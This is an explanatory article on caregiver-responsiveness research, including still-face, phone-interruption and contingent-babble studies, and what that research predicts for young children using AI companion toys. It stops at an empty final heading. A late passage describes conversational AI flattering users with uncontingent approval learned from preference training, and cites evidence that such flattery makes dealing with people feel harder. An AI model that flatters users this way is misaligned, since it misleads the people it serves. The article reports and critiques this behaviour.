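# What research on caregiver responsiveness predicts for children raised alongside AI companions

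## What is caregiver responsiveness, and which AI companions do young children meet?

Caregiver responsiveness is how a parent, relative or nursery worker responds to a young child's looks, cries, babbles, gestures and words. Developmental psychologists have studied it for decades because children whose caregivers respond promptly and suitably tend to talk earlier and form more secure relationships. Until recently, children had such exchanges almost only with people, but AI companions can now take part in them to some extent. An AI companion is a toy, robot or app that converses with a child and is presented as a friend or character. Hardly any studies have followed children who grow up with one, so predictions about these children rest mostly on older research into people, screens and simpler machines.

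### Five components of a response

A father, for example, is holding his one-year-old daughter at a window when a dog trots past. She points, says "da", and looks at his face. Within about a second he looks where she is pointing and says, "Yes, a dog! A big dog!" The dog barks and her face crumples. He draws her closer and tells her quietly that it was loud, it's gone now, and it looked like Grandma's dog. She points again, but he is reading a message on his phone and misses it. She slaps his chest, and he looks up, says sorry, and finds the dog again further down the street. A minute later his arm aches and he puts her down, though she protests.

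Psychologists call this back-and-forth "serve and return". The child makes a bid (a sound, look or gesture), and the partner answers it. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes it as a critical engine of development. Several things happen at once in the scene at the window, and it helps to consider them separately because a machine might manage only some of them.

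Timing is the simplest of these. The father's reply came soon enough for a baby to connect it with her own pointing. Researchers who record families at home often count conversational turns, exchanges in which child and partner each speak or vocalise within a few seconds of the other. The father's reply was also relevant, because he named the dog, which had her attention. Timing and relevance together make a reply contingent, meaning that it depends on what the child just did. A television presenter who asks a question, pauses and then cries "Great job!" only imitates contingency, since the praise comes whatever the child does.

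Emotional fit is the match between a caregiver's reply and the child's state. For example, a caregiver might meet excitement with excitement and fright with calm. Psychologists call caregivers sensitive when they notice a child's signals, read them correctly, and respond promptly and suitably. Sensitivity is broader than contingency because a prompt, relevant reply can still be the wrong one for a frightened child.

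Caregivers and children also communicate through gaze, touch and pointing. The father and daughter shared joint attention when they both looked at the dog and each knew that the other was looking. For a child with almost no words, joint attention conveys most of the meaning.

The last component is a partner with needs and a shared history. The father had a phone, a sore arm and a memory of Grandma's dog. His needs caused him to miss a bid, and he and his child recovered from the miss, which psychologists call repair. Shah and Murphy-Reuter, drawing on the surgeon Dana Suskind's book *Human Raised*, argue that such friction is valuable because it teaches children to deal with another person's wishes. Shared history also underlies attachment security, which is how far a child uses a particular caregiver as a source of comfort and a base for exploring. *DinoCompanion* (2025), a design paper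 for a companion robot, starts from the psychiatrist John Bowlby's theory that consistent, sensitive care gives children that comfort and that base. This component is looser than the other four because a machine could have a memory without having any needs, while a person always has both.

### The products in late 2026

Soft toys are the most familiar form of AI companion. Curio, an American company, makes Grem and Gabbo, and China's Haivivi sells BubblePal, a device that attaches to a stuffed animal. Huawei's plush Smart Hanhan costs 399 yuan (about $56) and has round eye displays that react to touch or voice, according to TrendForce. Robots such as Miko 3 and Loona add a moving body and a face on a screen. Voice assistants are a borderline case, but Amazon's Alexa now runs as a full chatbot on many Echo speakers, including ones that parents bought years ago for music and timers. Chatbot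 apps reach small children mainly through another person's phone. In the Brookings podcast episode *AI and toddlers* (2026), the early-childhood researcher Sweta Shah pointed out that a minimum age of 13 does little when an older sibling or a parent uses the tool in the same room.

Makers of AI toys mainly target children aged three and up. *A super-duper awesome pet*, a study of preschoolers' play, notes that the toys are advertised as social companions for children as young as three, and Haivivi's *From Babble to Debate* markets BubblePal for ages three to eight. *AI Toys*, a report by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews children's media, found toys labelled 13+ whose advertising features children aged three to eight. In the organization's poll of parents, only 22% wanted an AI toy to act as a companion and 56% explicitly did not, while most wanted it for learning.

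It is harder to say how many children use AI companions. On the Brookings podcast, the psychologist Kathy Hirsh-Pasek cited a Boston Children's Hospital survey of parents in which more than half of children aged three to nine encountered AI daily. But an encounter might mean talking to an AI toy bear or watching a generated video, and the survey's age range excludes children under three.

Sales figures for AI toys vary too much to all cover the same products. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) cites an estimate from SNS Insider, a company that sells market reports, that 22 million AI toys were sold worldwide in 2025, 10 million of them educational. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* values AI toys at nearly $35 billion. If both numbers described one year's sales, the average toy would cost about $1,600.

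The Chinese numbers have a similar problem. Zhang (2025), in *China's Booming AI Toy Industry Faces Shakeout Soon, Experts Predict*, reports an industry ministry estimate of 24.6 billion yuan for 2024 and a forecast of 29 billion (about $4.1 billion) for 2025. IT之家's *消息称“AI玩具”赛道火热* (2026), a technology news report, repeats the 29 billion as the size of the 2025 market, with 34.2 billion expected for 2026. Yet the large online retailer JD.com sold nearly 7 million AI toys in 2025 for just under 700 million yuan, or roughly 100 yuan each, according to Capital FM's *From pocket pets to chatty parrots*. That is about 2% of the ministry's forecast for that year. The ministry presumably counts much more than talking toys for small children, and some startups sell to lonely adults, as Caixin Global's *China's AI Toy Story* (2026) notes. Caixin also gives a more useful figure for a single product.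 Haivivi had sold more than 250,000 BubblePals by August 2025, when most rivals' sales on the shopping site Taobao were in the low thousands.

Buyers return many of the toys. IT之家 cites industry reports of return rates above 50%, though a Taobao seller in Zhang's article put the rate below 20%, down from as much as 40%. Even at the lower rate, sales overstate the number of children who talk to one of these toys week after week, which is the kind of use that would matter for development.

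### How a talking toy works

The electronics in an AI toy are cheap. Zhang quotes a trade representative who priced the core chip module at as little as 20 yuan, and a shop assistant who said that the module, some sensors and batteries will turn an ordinary plush toy into an AI toy. The expensive part is the language model, which runs in a data centre. Most AI toys rely on the leading general-purpose models, according to Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025); Curio and Loona use OpenAI's, and cheaper Chinese toys often use ByteDance's Doubao.

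An AI companion produces a spoken reply in several steps. A microphone picks up sound, either all the time or after a button press or a wake word. Software estimates when the child has finished, mostly from silence, although young children often pause mid-sentence. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text. A language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict what comes next, receives this text with the maker's standing instructions (be cheerful, keep it short, avoid certain subjects) and sometimes notes from earlier chats. It generates a written reply, a filter may check it, and a synthetic voice reads it out. Each step adds delay, and an early mistake carries through to the reply.

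If a toy with this design took the father's place at the window, it would not register the girl's pointing finger or her glance back. It would pick up only "da", which the speech recogniser may render as "dad", as "the", or as nothing. Even the best language model can do little with that. Four years later the same girl can say "I saw a big dog and it scared me", and the same toy can produce a fitting answer. What a child gets from a toy therefore depends on her age as much as on the model, and babies get the least.

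| Component | What a typical talking toy supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A reply to most spoken turns, after a lag | Any answer to looks, gestures and most babble |
| Relevance | A good match to the child's words, if recognition works | Whatever the child is looking at or holding |
| Emotional fit | Kind wording in a cheerful voice | The child's face, and tone of voice once speech becomes text |
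| Bodily cues | Sometimes screen eyes, touch sensors or movement | Joint attention, and being held |
| Needs and shared history | Sometimes notes on past conversations | Real needs, and a life together outside the chat |

Engineers can close some of these gaps. The World Economic Forum's *Our children risk learning to be human from a machine* (2026) lists the signs that still let preschoolers recognise AI, such as a pause slightly too long or phrasing that sounds like an adult reading a script, and calls them fixable. Some newer systems process sound directly instead of converting it to text, so they keep the tone of voice. More expensive toys have cameras, which their makers say can recognise emotions from a child's face. For now, the toys perform well below what is advertised. Common Sense Media's testers found significant delays, replies to background noise and missed questions, and Chinese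 buyers complain that the promised long-term memory is missing.

The fifth component is harder to engineer than the others. A company can add memory and script a show of need. Hirsh-Pasek described toys that respond to a child leaving for school with "Oh, you have to leave me?" But nothing happens to the toy if the child goes, so the line gives the child more practice in guilt than in consideration. The shared history is also fragile. Some companions cap free use at 30 hours a month, and when the robot Moxie went off the market, the autistic children who had grown attached to it lost it.

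### The dispute

On 16 September 2025, nineteen researchers, including psychologists, neuroscientists and paediatricians, published *Scientists issue urgent warning about AI and young children* (Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, 2025), a short public statement about AI use from birth to age three. They based their concern on the complexity of development in those years. Three days later, five authors gave fuller reasons in *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact with AI* (Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, 2025). They argue that babies bond through touch, eye contact, words and physiology together, and that AI offers exchanges that are "contingent, but emotionally hollow". They add that the social brain responds to the slightly irregular timing of real people, and that a partner that never tires or objects would leave a child badly prepared for other two-year-olds.

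The commentary says more than once that its authors "simply do not know" what these exchanges will do, and it favours AI tools that help parents and clinicians. It argues for precaution by extrapolating from what humans do for babies. Some of its concerns fit future products better than current ones. For example, it warns about timing that is too perfect, while testers of actual toys complain of lag. Current products do, however, already offer endless patience.

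A more hopeful view is that contingent exchange supports learning whether a person or a machine provides it. Ying Xu, who studies children and AI at Harvard, argued in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary* (2024) that children learn about the world through conversation but do not always have a willing adult to answer their "why" and "how" questions, so a machine that could hold similar conversations would greatly expand their chances to learn. She told the Harvard Graduate School of Education that AI characters that ask questions during reading can improve comprehension and vocabulary. She also said that AI cannot fully replicate the follow-up questions and relationship-building that people bring. Xu and He (2026), in *Growing up with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treat talk with AI as similar to talk with humans in some ways and different in others. Haivivi, which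 has a commercial interest in the claim, markets its BubblePal toy as a source of serve and return without mentioning these differences.

The two camps mostly have children of different ages in mind, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. The warning is about babies' and toddlers' relationships, while Xu's evidence measures what older children who can already converse learn. Lauren Girouard, another researcher in the field, likewise told PBS News in *Helpful or harmful?* (2026) that children can learn information from technology by preschool age. The camps mainly disagree about children of about three to five, whom the toy companies are targeting. The Canadian Paediatric Society and Common Sense Media both advise against any AI toy before age five.

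Suskind, who signed the warning, writes that developing brains do not distinguish artificial from human input as long as it is responsive. Either side could cite this claim. If she is right, a machine's answer might teach a child a word as well as a parent's does, but it might equally teach the child what to expect from a friend.

### How little direct research exists

A team at the University of Cambridge searched four databases for research on generative-AI toys for children aged five and under. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* reports that seven of the 346 results qualified. These studies dealt with AI literacy, toy design and user experience, and the team found little to no evidence on development, education or mental health. Spichak reports that all seven date from 2019 to 2022, before large language models spread through consumer products, and that only one of the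 toys, a reading robot named Luka, is on sale. The Cambridge researchers have since filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, which lets them study the toy's replies but not the children's development.

Wider searches find more studies but leave the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence in Early Years Education* covers 64 studies of AI for children from birth to six, including studies of speech-analysis systems and robots. Most concern language and thinking, and few look at social or emotional outcomes. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports from 2020 to 2025, and Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that 5.26% explored relationships and attachment, which would match two documents out of 38. Since these were mostly policy papers, the percentage reflects what organisations chose to write about more than what scientists have tested.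 Axios' *Chatbots' new job* reported in July 2025 that no long-term study of chatbot use existed, and in June 2026 the Cambridge psychologist Emily Goodacre was still calling for such studies of AI toys.

### From older research to a prediction

Direct evidence is so scarce that a forecast has to be inferred in three steps: establishing whether responsiveness affects development at all, which of its components has that effect, and whether an AI companion supplies or displaces that component.

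Responsive parents have more talkative children on average, but their responsiveness may not be the cause. Parents also pass on genes, and a talkative baby draws more replies from anyone. Experiments that change the care children receive can separate these explanations. The most drastic is the Bucharest trial, which randomly assigned children in Romanian institutions to foster care or care as usual.

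Such studies report their results as effect sizes, which put differences from different tests on one scale. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of children score within one SD of the average. If a vocabulary test has an SD of 15 points and the children of trained parents score 3 points higher, the effect is 0.2 SD, and the average child in the trained group outscores about 58% of the other group. With an effect of 0.5 SD, that child would outscore about 69%. Small samples slightly exaggerate effects, so many reviews use Hedges' g, which shrinks the estimate. With a total of 20 children, for example, 0.50 becomes about 0.48.

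To find out which part of responsiveness matters, an experiment has to remove one ingredient and keep the rest. The usual method is a yoked control, which replays to one child the responses another child received, so that the amount is the same but the responses are no longer contingent on what the child does. Comparisons of video with live people also help. Infants and toddlers learn less from video than from the same demonstration given live, which is called the video deficit, and the lack of contingency is one of several possible explanations. The social gating hypothesis goes further and proposes that social interaction switches on or strengthens infants' learning of speech. Children learn language from 10,000 to 100,000 times less of it than GPT-3 was trained on, and an article in Nautilus credits part of that efficiency to close relationships with people who want to teach them. A good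 talking toy could help if contingency accounts for most of the benefit of responsive care, but today's toys can't provide joint attention or an attachment if babies need those.

Even a toy with the right parts could leave a child worse off through displacement, which happens when a device replaces time or talk with people. If a child asks the bear why the moon follows the car while her tired parent concentrates on the motorway, she gains an answer she would not otherwise have had, but if she asks it at dinner, she may lose a conversation with her father. A log of the bear's use would look the same in both cases, so a study has to find out who else was there and what they would have said.

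## What happens when a partner stops responding to a baby, and then starts again?

Researchers can test whether babies expect a response by having a caregiver briefly stop responding. The American psychologist Edward Tronick and his colleagues published a procedure for this in 1978, and developmental psychologists have used it ever since. A mother sits facing her baby, who is usually between three and six months old, and plays with him as she would at home. On a signal, she lets her face go blank and stops talking, touching and reacting, but stays in her chair. After about two minutes, she starts playing again. Psychologists call the middle stage the still face and the last stage the reunion. They film all three stages and later code how much of each the baby spends smiling, fussing or looking away.

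A typical baby notices within seconds when his mother stops responding. He smiles or coos at her blank face, looks away, then looks back and tries again. After several failed attempts, he may turn away for longer or start to cry. When she starts responding again, he brightens but often stays fretful.

### How strongly babies react

By 2009 researchers had used the still-face procedure in more than 80 studies. Judi Mesman and two colleagues at Leiden University combined the results in a meta-analysis. They confirmed that babies show less pleasure, look at the adult less and become more upset during the still face, and that some of the upset carries over into the reunion. The effect hardly depended on the baby's sex, the family's level of risk or the length of the stages.

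The rise in distress is moderate on average. To plan their own experiment, Mikić, Bergmann and colleagues (2025, *Just a second, mommy's here*) used a low-end estimate from the earlier meta-analysis, equivalent to roughly 0.45 SD. With an effect of that size, the average baby facing a still face is more upset than about two-thirds of babies during ordinary play.

In *Effects of Maternal Depression in the Still-Face Paradigm*, Graham, Blissett and colleagues (2018) calculated how babies whose mothers were not depressed divided their time. When the mother's face went still, the share of time these babies spent showing pleasure fell by about 15 percentage points, and the share spent looking away rose by about 16. Distress rose by only 5 points at first, but after she started responding again it was about 11 points above its starting level, with a margin of error from 2 to 20. (The paper labels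 these figures "d", the usual symbol for an effect in standard deviations, but they are differences in percentage of time.)

According to *The effects of maternal behavior on the emotional reactivity and emotion regulation* (van Adrichem, 2014), Mesman and her colleagues found that babies with more sensitive mothers showed more pleasure during the still face, although sensitivity made no difference to their distress. Babies who stayed happier and less upset were also more likely to be securely attached at age one. Perhaps months of prompt responses had taught them that their mother would respond again, but an easy-going temperament might contribute to both results. In van Adrichem's own study of 66 mothers and babies, however, the babies of more sensitive mothers had larger rises in distress and heart rate at six months. A baby who is used to getting responses may protest more when they stop,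 so the amount of protest is a poor measure of how well he is cared for.

Maternal depression offers a natural test of whether babies get used to a lack of response, since depressed mothers are often less sensitive and more withdrawn. Some researchers had predicted that these babies would hardly react to a still face. Graham and colleagues pooled seven studies, covering 265 babies of depressed mothers and 320 others, about three to five months old. The two groups changed by similar amounts from one stage to the next. The comparison is rough, because the true difference in the rise in distress could be up to 12 points in either direction, and the team could not obtain data from four other eligible studies. Still, the results give no sign that babies stop expecting a response after a few months with a less responsive parent.

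Graham and colleagues did find one difference. Babies of depressed mothers showed more pleasure during the still face itself, which the researchers interpreted as a way of coping or of winning the mother back. But the gap was just under one percentage point, or about one second in a two-minute stage, which is too small to support a theory of coping.

### Contingency or a smiling face?

During a still face, the baby loses his mother's smile, voice and touch as well as her replies to what he does. The blank stare is also strange. The procedure therefore can't show whether babies miss the replies or just the friendly face. This matters for AI companions because a toymaker can supply a friendly face cheaply.

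In the 1980s, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen found a way to separate a mother's warmth from her responsiveness. They put mothers and their babies, who were about two months old, in different rooms and linked them by live video and sound. After a few minutes of happy interaction, they played the baby a recording of his mother from earlier in the session. Her smiles and voice were as warm as before, but she was no longer responding to what he was doing. This was an unusual yoked control, because the baby received the replies to his own earlier behaviour. Murray and Trevarthen reported that the babies looked away, frowned and became unsettled during the replay.

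The original replay study tested only a handful of babies, and it showed the replay after the live stage, when a two-month-old may be tired or bored anyway. Philippe Rochat and colleagues tried to repeat the result in 1998 and found no reliable sign that babies of that age could tell a replay from a live link. A year later, Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues controlled for order by switching from live to replay and back to live without a visible break. Their babies became less engaged during the replay and recovered when the live link returned, which tiredness would not explain. Babies probably begin to notice at around two months when a partner is no longer responding to what they do, but the studies at that age are small and their results conflict.

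Later experimenters have varied the still face to see which signals help. Mikić and colleagues describe one study in which mothers kept a blank face but went on talking, and the babies reacted just as they did to a silent still face. Touch helped more, particularly when the mother stroked or moved the baby instead of just resting a hand on him. A voice alone seems to be a weak substitute for a person. The result doesn't apply directly to a plush bear, though, because a baby is used to seeing his mother's face move when she talks but has never seen the bear's face move.

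The replay experiments suggest that an AI toy's cheerful remarks would be mostly unrelated to anything a six-month-old did, much like the recorded mother's, because he has no words for the toy to recognise. A four-year-old who speaks clearly would get something closer to the live link.

### When the parent looks at a phone

Parents rarely stare blankly at their babies, but they do look at phones, so researchers have adapted the still-face procedure to include them. The best comparison is *Tiny Screens, Big Impact* (Dinzinger, Greif and colleagues, 2025), a Salzburg study in which the same babies experienced both a classic still face and a phone interruption, in random order. The analysis covered 65 mothers and their babies, who were six months old on average. In the phone stage, each mother did a crossword on a smartphone for two minutes and could talk to, touch and look at her baby.

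| Share of time | Play | Phone | Reunion after phone | Still face | Reunion after still face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby protests | 7% | 28% | 20% | 32% | 23% |
| Mother looks at baby's face | 88% | 8% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Mother talks to baby | 88% | 32% | 89% | 0% | 89% |
| Mother touches baby soothingly | 18% | 15% | 19% | 0% | 21% |

The babies protested almost as much when their mothers used the phone as they did during the still face, even though mothers using the phone kept up most of their touching and about a third of their talking. The babies' average heart rate rose from about 137 to 142 beats a minute in both cases. In the reunion, mothers immediately returned to their usual looking and talking, but the babies still protested nearly three times as much as at the start. The crossword was harder to interrupt than many everyday uses of a phone, so the results probably apply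 more to deep absorption than to a quick glance.

In Berlin, Mikić and colleagues tested a situation closer to everyday texting. They had 52 mothers spend eight minutes playing with their babies, who were five to six months old, and another eight minutes answering up to four WhatsApp messages in the baby's presence. While texting, the mothers responded to fewer of their babies' sounds and did so more slowly, and the babies showed less pleasure. Distress rose only among babies who had played first and then lost their mother's attention. Mothers whose babies were more upset adapted by spending less time on the phone and doing more to stay in touch with them.

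A Dutch team looked for the same disruption in the brain. In *Maternal technoference decreases brain-to-brain synchrony during mother-infant interaction*, van den Heuvel, Mosińska and colleagues (2026) simultaneously recorded the electrical brain activity of 33 mothers and their babies, who were about nine months old. "Technoference" is the field's word for devices interrupting people. Each pair played for two minutes, then the mother looked at her phone and ignored the baby for two minutes. They repeated this cycle before a final reunion. The researchers measured how consistently one brain's rhythm led or lagged behind the other's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

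In the alpha band, a range of rhythms the team considered important in social contact, synchrony fell from 0.364 to 0.357 in the first phone stage and from 0.367 to 0.358 in the second, then rose to 0.373 in the reunion. These changes are tiny on the synchrony scale, but they amount to 0.4 or 0.5 SD because the pairs differed little from one another. In a slower band, synchrony fell the first time the mother picked up her phone but not the second.

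The drop in synchrony is hard to interpret. Mothers were silent while they looked at their phones, and because both their brains and their babies' brains follow the rhythm of the mother's speech, silence alone might lower synchrony. Van den Heuvel and colleagues raise this possibility and acknowledge that the field has no settled theory of what the measure captures. The return to normal is also only partly reassuring, because the same babies' moods had not fully recovered in the reunion.

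The study also had no condition in which the mother read a book or talked to a visitor, so it cannot separate the effect of a phone from that of an unavailable mother. Two other experiments, summarised by Mikić and colleagues, compared screens with other interruptions. In one, researchers randomly assigned mothers of ten-month-olds to answer text messages, answer an experimenter's questions in person, or play without interruption. Both interruptions raised the babies' heart rates and distress, and texting caused more distress than conversation. In the other, parents of one- and two-year-olds filled in a questionnaire on a tablet or on paper, and the quality of their interaction with the child dropped in both cases. The parent's unavailability seems to account for most of the effect, and the phone may add to it by being unusually absorbing.

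These experiments apply directly to a parent who chats with an AI model while holding a baby, since that parent is as unavailable as one who is texting. The experiments are less relevant to a baby's own AI companion, because in all of them the partner who stopped responding was a person the baby already knew.

### What a few minutes of distress can show

The still-face experiment is good evidence of how babies react in the moment when their mothers stop responding. The experimenter controls when the mother stops, and each baby is compared with himself, so the loss of response must be what upsets him. The experiment doesn't show whether the upset has lasting effects. It lasts only a few minutes, and nobody has assigned babies to months of unresponsive care to find out, because that would be unethical.

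The limited evidence on whether babies recover within a session is mixed. *The Technologically Mediated Motherhood Constellation* (Cerniglia and Cimino, 2026) reports that in an earlier phone experiment by Myruski and colleagues, babies had not fully recovered by the end of the reunion. In the experiment with ten-month-olds, however, babies were no more upset after their mothers texted than before. Learning may also survive an interruption. *Quality of Mother-Child Interaction Before, During, and After Smartphone Use* describes an experiment in which Konrad and colleagues interrupted parents with texts while they were showing their children how to make a rattle. *No evidence for adult smartphone use affecting attribution of communicative intention*, a later study with toddlers, reports that Konrad and colleagues found no evidence that the texts reduced imitation.

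Some of the distress may even be a sign of healthy development. *Quality of Mother-Child Interaction* also describes research by Goldstein and colleagues, who found that five-month-olds babble more when an adult's face goes still, presumably to get the adult to respond again. The babies whose babbling increased most had better language at age one. They had apparently learned that making a sound usually gets a reply.

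A baby who hardly reacts is difficult to interpret. *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior, dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry*, another phone study, raises the possibility that babies whose mothers are often on their phones get used to it and respond less. But Dinzinger and colleagues found no link between mothers' daily phone use and their babies' protest, and the babies of depressed mothers had not become indifferent either. Calm could come from confidence, habit or temperament, and researchers can't tell which from two minutes of video.

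The averages also have limits. Most mothers in the three phone studies had been to university, and the babies most upset by the interruption tended to drop out of the data. Mikić and colleagues, for instance, excluded seven of their 67 babies for crying more than half of the time. The published numbers may therefore understate how upset some babies get.

Cerniglia and Cimino suggest that small ruptures might accumulate and shape what a baby expects of his mother, without necessarily causing a disorder. This hypothesis is plausible, but it concerns thousands of interruptions over months, and the still-face experiment tests only one or two. An AI companion could also stop responding permanently if its maker shuts it down, and no laboratory has tested a rupture without a reunion.

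### How often ordinary partners are out of step

All babies have many of their signals missed, so it is unlikely that every miss does harm. Goldstein and colleagues found that parents respond to 30 to 50% of their babies' sounds. In the 1980s, Tronick and Andrew Gianino coded faces, voices and gaze during ordinary play and estimated that mothers and babies are in matching states about 30% of the time or less. The rest of the time, one may be smiling while the other looks away, or one may want to keep playing when the other has had enough. Most of these mismatches are brief, because the pair moves in and out of matching states every few seconds. They usually return to a match when one partner notices and adjusts.

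Tronick built his account of early development on these observations. Cerniglia and Cimino summarise it as a process in which both partners try to coordinate, inevitably fail at times, and ideally repair the failure. A baby who fusses, gets a new response and calms down has learned that he can change what happens to him and that bad moments pass. On this view, he gains more from successful repair than from unbroken harmony. The still face upsets him because nothing he does can repair the mismatch.

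György Gergely and John Watson proposed that for roughly the first three months babies are most interested in events that follow their own movements perfectly, such as the sight of their own kicking legs, and that they learn from these where their bodies end. In their account, babies then become more interested in events that depend on them often but not always, which is how other people behave. The main evidence is an experiment that Watson ran with Lorraine Bahrick, in which five-month-olds saw a live video of their own legs beside a video of legs that moved independently of theirs. They looked longer at the independent legs. This shows that events that follow babies' movements perfectly lose their appeal by five months, but the experiment compared these only with events that didn't depend on the babies at all, so the preference for something in between is an inference.

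Joseph Jaffe, Beatrice Beebe and colleagues (2001) found better support for a middle range of coordination. They recorded the sounds and pauses of 88 babies at four months, with their mothers and with a stranger, and calculated how closely each partner's timing followed the other's. Babies from moderately coordinated pairs were the most likely to be securely attached at twelve months, while very loose and very tight coordination both went with insecurity. One explanation is that a mother and baby who are wary of each other monitor every sound, which tightens their timing. Tight timing would then be a symptom of a strained relationship and not its cause, and a machine that answered with perfect regularity would not necessarily make a baby insecure.

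A machine that responds imperfectly would not automatically fall into the healthy middle range of responsiveness either. When a girl points at a dog and her father misses it at first but then sees it, the delay and the recovery both depend on what she does. If a toy pauses because its server is busy, she can't influence the pause or learn from it.

### Does an AI companion remove useful friction?

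In *The Hidden Danger Inside AI Toys for Kids*, Dana Suskind (2025) argues that children "grow through mismatches and repairs", and that the friction of a parent's missteps helps them develop resilience, flexibility and control over their emotions. She fears that children used to an endlessly patient, affirming companion will be less prepared for real people. Better engineering would not resolve this concern, because a more convincing companion would still be a new kind of social experience with unknown long-term effects.

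Suskind treats two kinds of friction as one. The first is misunderstanding, when the partner misses or misreads what the child meant. The second is a conflict of needs, when a brother wants the red crayon too or a mother is too tired for another story. AI companions do produce misunderstanding, and current toys mishear so often that a child may well meet more mismatches in ten minutes with one than in ten minutes with her grandmother.

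The toy is much worse at repair. A grandmother who has misheard can see the child's face fall, guess again and check whether she is right. A toy that has misheard usually has no sign that anything went wrong, so it carries on about the wrong subject until the child repeats herself or gives up. The child may get some practice at speaking clearly, but she gets little experience of a partner working to understand her, which is the part of repair that Tronick's account depends on.

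An AI companion does remove one kind of friction, conflicts of need, but the research on mismatch supports Suskind's argument less than she suggests. Tronick, Gianino and Jaffe studied babies in their first year, whose mothers were mostly trying to adapt to them. Children learn to give way to another person's wishes later, largely between about two and six, and that learning may work quite differently. It is reasonable to think children learn to share by having to share, but the still-face experiments and the 30% figure are not evidence for it.

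How much a child loses also depends on who else is in her life. Suskind, quoted in Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), compares AI relationships to processed food and says that "if all you eat is fruit snacks", real fruit will not taste as sweet. Much of the argument depends on the word "all". A girl who talks to an AI teddy bear for twenty minutes and then spends the afternoon with two brothers still has enough people who object to her plans. An only child who turns to the bear whenever her parents are busy might not, particularly if she also spends little time with other children.

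The analogy's second claim is that even the girl with brothers might come to find people disappointing after a companion that always agrees. Something like this may happen in older users. In *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, Compton and Nagendran (2026) cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues reporting that AI flattery makes dealing with people feel harder and less satisfying over time. Nobody has shown this in preschoolers, and no study has measured whether children who use AI companions become worse at handling disagreement, waiting their turn or making up after a quarrel. Suskind's prediction is testable, but for now it is only plausible.

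Suskind also warns against engineering substitutes for things we don't yet understand. Her example is Justus von Liebig, the nineteenth-century chemist who created one of the first infant formulas. A French physician tried it on four newborns, and all of them died within days. This is a good argument for testing a product before selling it, but a weaker one that no substitute can ever be good enough, because later chemists improved infant formula and millions of babies have grown up on it.

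Compton and Nagendran think designers could restore some of the missing friction. They complain that conversational AI approves of whatever a user says, and they trace this to a common training method. People compare possible replies and pick the one that seems more helpful, polite or empathetic, and developers then train the model towards the kind of reply people prefer. People tend to prefer agreement, so the model's approval hardly varies with what the user did. In behavioural terms, this approval is non-contingent, even when it arrives quickly and fits the topic.

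Compton and Nagendran illustrate the alternative with a user who tells an AI, "You didn't do a good job on that." An agreeable system apologises, while a contingent one replies that it is willing to improve but that the comment is hard to act on, and asks what went wrong. They suggest adding a second model that estimates how a remark would affect another person, and judging systems on whole conversations instead of single replies. They say they are not aiming for a harsher AI. Warmth is often the right response, and praise teaches something when it follows good apologies but not bad ones.

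Compton and Nagendran's paper is a proposal without data, mainly about adolescents, but a version for small children is easy to imagine. If a four-year-old shouts "Stupid bear, do it again!", the bear could say that it likes playing but wants her to ask nicely, and then wait. That would teach her more than instant obedience. But when her brother gets fed up and leaves with the toy she wanted, she has to persuade him to play again. The bear wants nothing, so she only has to find the phrase that restarts it. Compton and Nagendran warn that users may learn to please the model instead of learning to get on with people, and a four-year-old could well learn that "please" works on the bear without connecting it to her brother.

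## Does responsive talk cause language growth?

Babies protest when a partner stops responding, but this doesn't show that they learn from the replies, because they could just dislike the silence. To test whether replies help babies learn to talk, researchers have to change how adults respond and then measure the babies' speech. Michael Goldstein, who also studied babbling during the still-face procedure, published the cleanest experiment of this kind in 2003 with Andrew King and Meredith West.

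### Answering babble on cue

Goldstein and his colleagues took their idea from songbirds. Young male cowbirds refine their songs partly through the reactions of females. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* describes how a female makes a small stroke with her wing after a song she prefers. Females don't sing, so they give the males useful feedback but no song to copy.

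In the human version, 30 mothers brought their eight-month-olds to a playroom at Indiana University. An experimenter told each mother through headphones when to smile, move closer and touch her baby. Half of the mothers got the instruction just after their baby made a sound. Each of the others got it at the times recorded for a mother in the first group, so the timing of her smiles and touches was unrelated to her own baby's babbling. This stage lasted about ten minutes, with ordinary play before and after it.

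The babies who got replies on cue soon produced more mature sounds. Their vowels became fuller, and more of their syllables moved quickly from a consonant to a vowel, as in "ba". *Vocal development in a large scale crosslinguistic corpus* (Cychosz et al., 2021) describes these "canonical" syllables as a critical milestone in learning to speak. The yoked babies did not improve. The babies who got replies on cue kept making the better sounds after the instructions stopped, and they can't have been imitating their mothers, who had responded with smiles and touches instead of words. Goldstein told Science News, in *Babble Rousers*, that this was "a basic type of social learning".

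Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade then tested whether babies also learn from what a reply contains. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), mothers responded with speech when their nine-and-a-half-month-old babies babbled. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, some mothers used a clear vowel and others used a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Babies who heard vowels in response to their babbling made more vowels, and those who heard words made more consonant–vowel syllables. Babies who heard the same kinds of speech, but not timed to their babbling, did not pick up the pattern.

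Only the timing differed between the groups, so these experiments show that contingency can change how a baby babbles. But they lasted less than an hour and measured syllables, so they can't show that a baby who gets more replies will know more words at three. *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* describes adults at home as more likely to answer speech-like sounds, and babies as more likely to make those sounds after an answer. Small effects could therefore add up, but testing this takes months or years.

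### Do children of responsive parents talk better?

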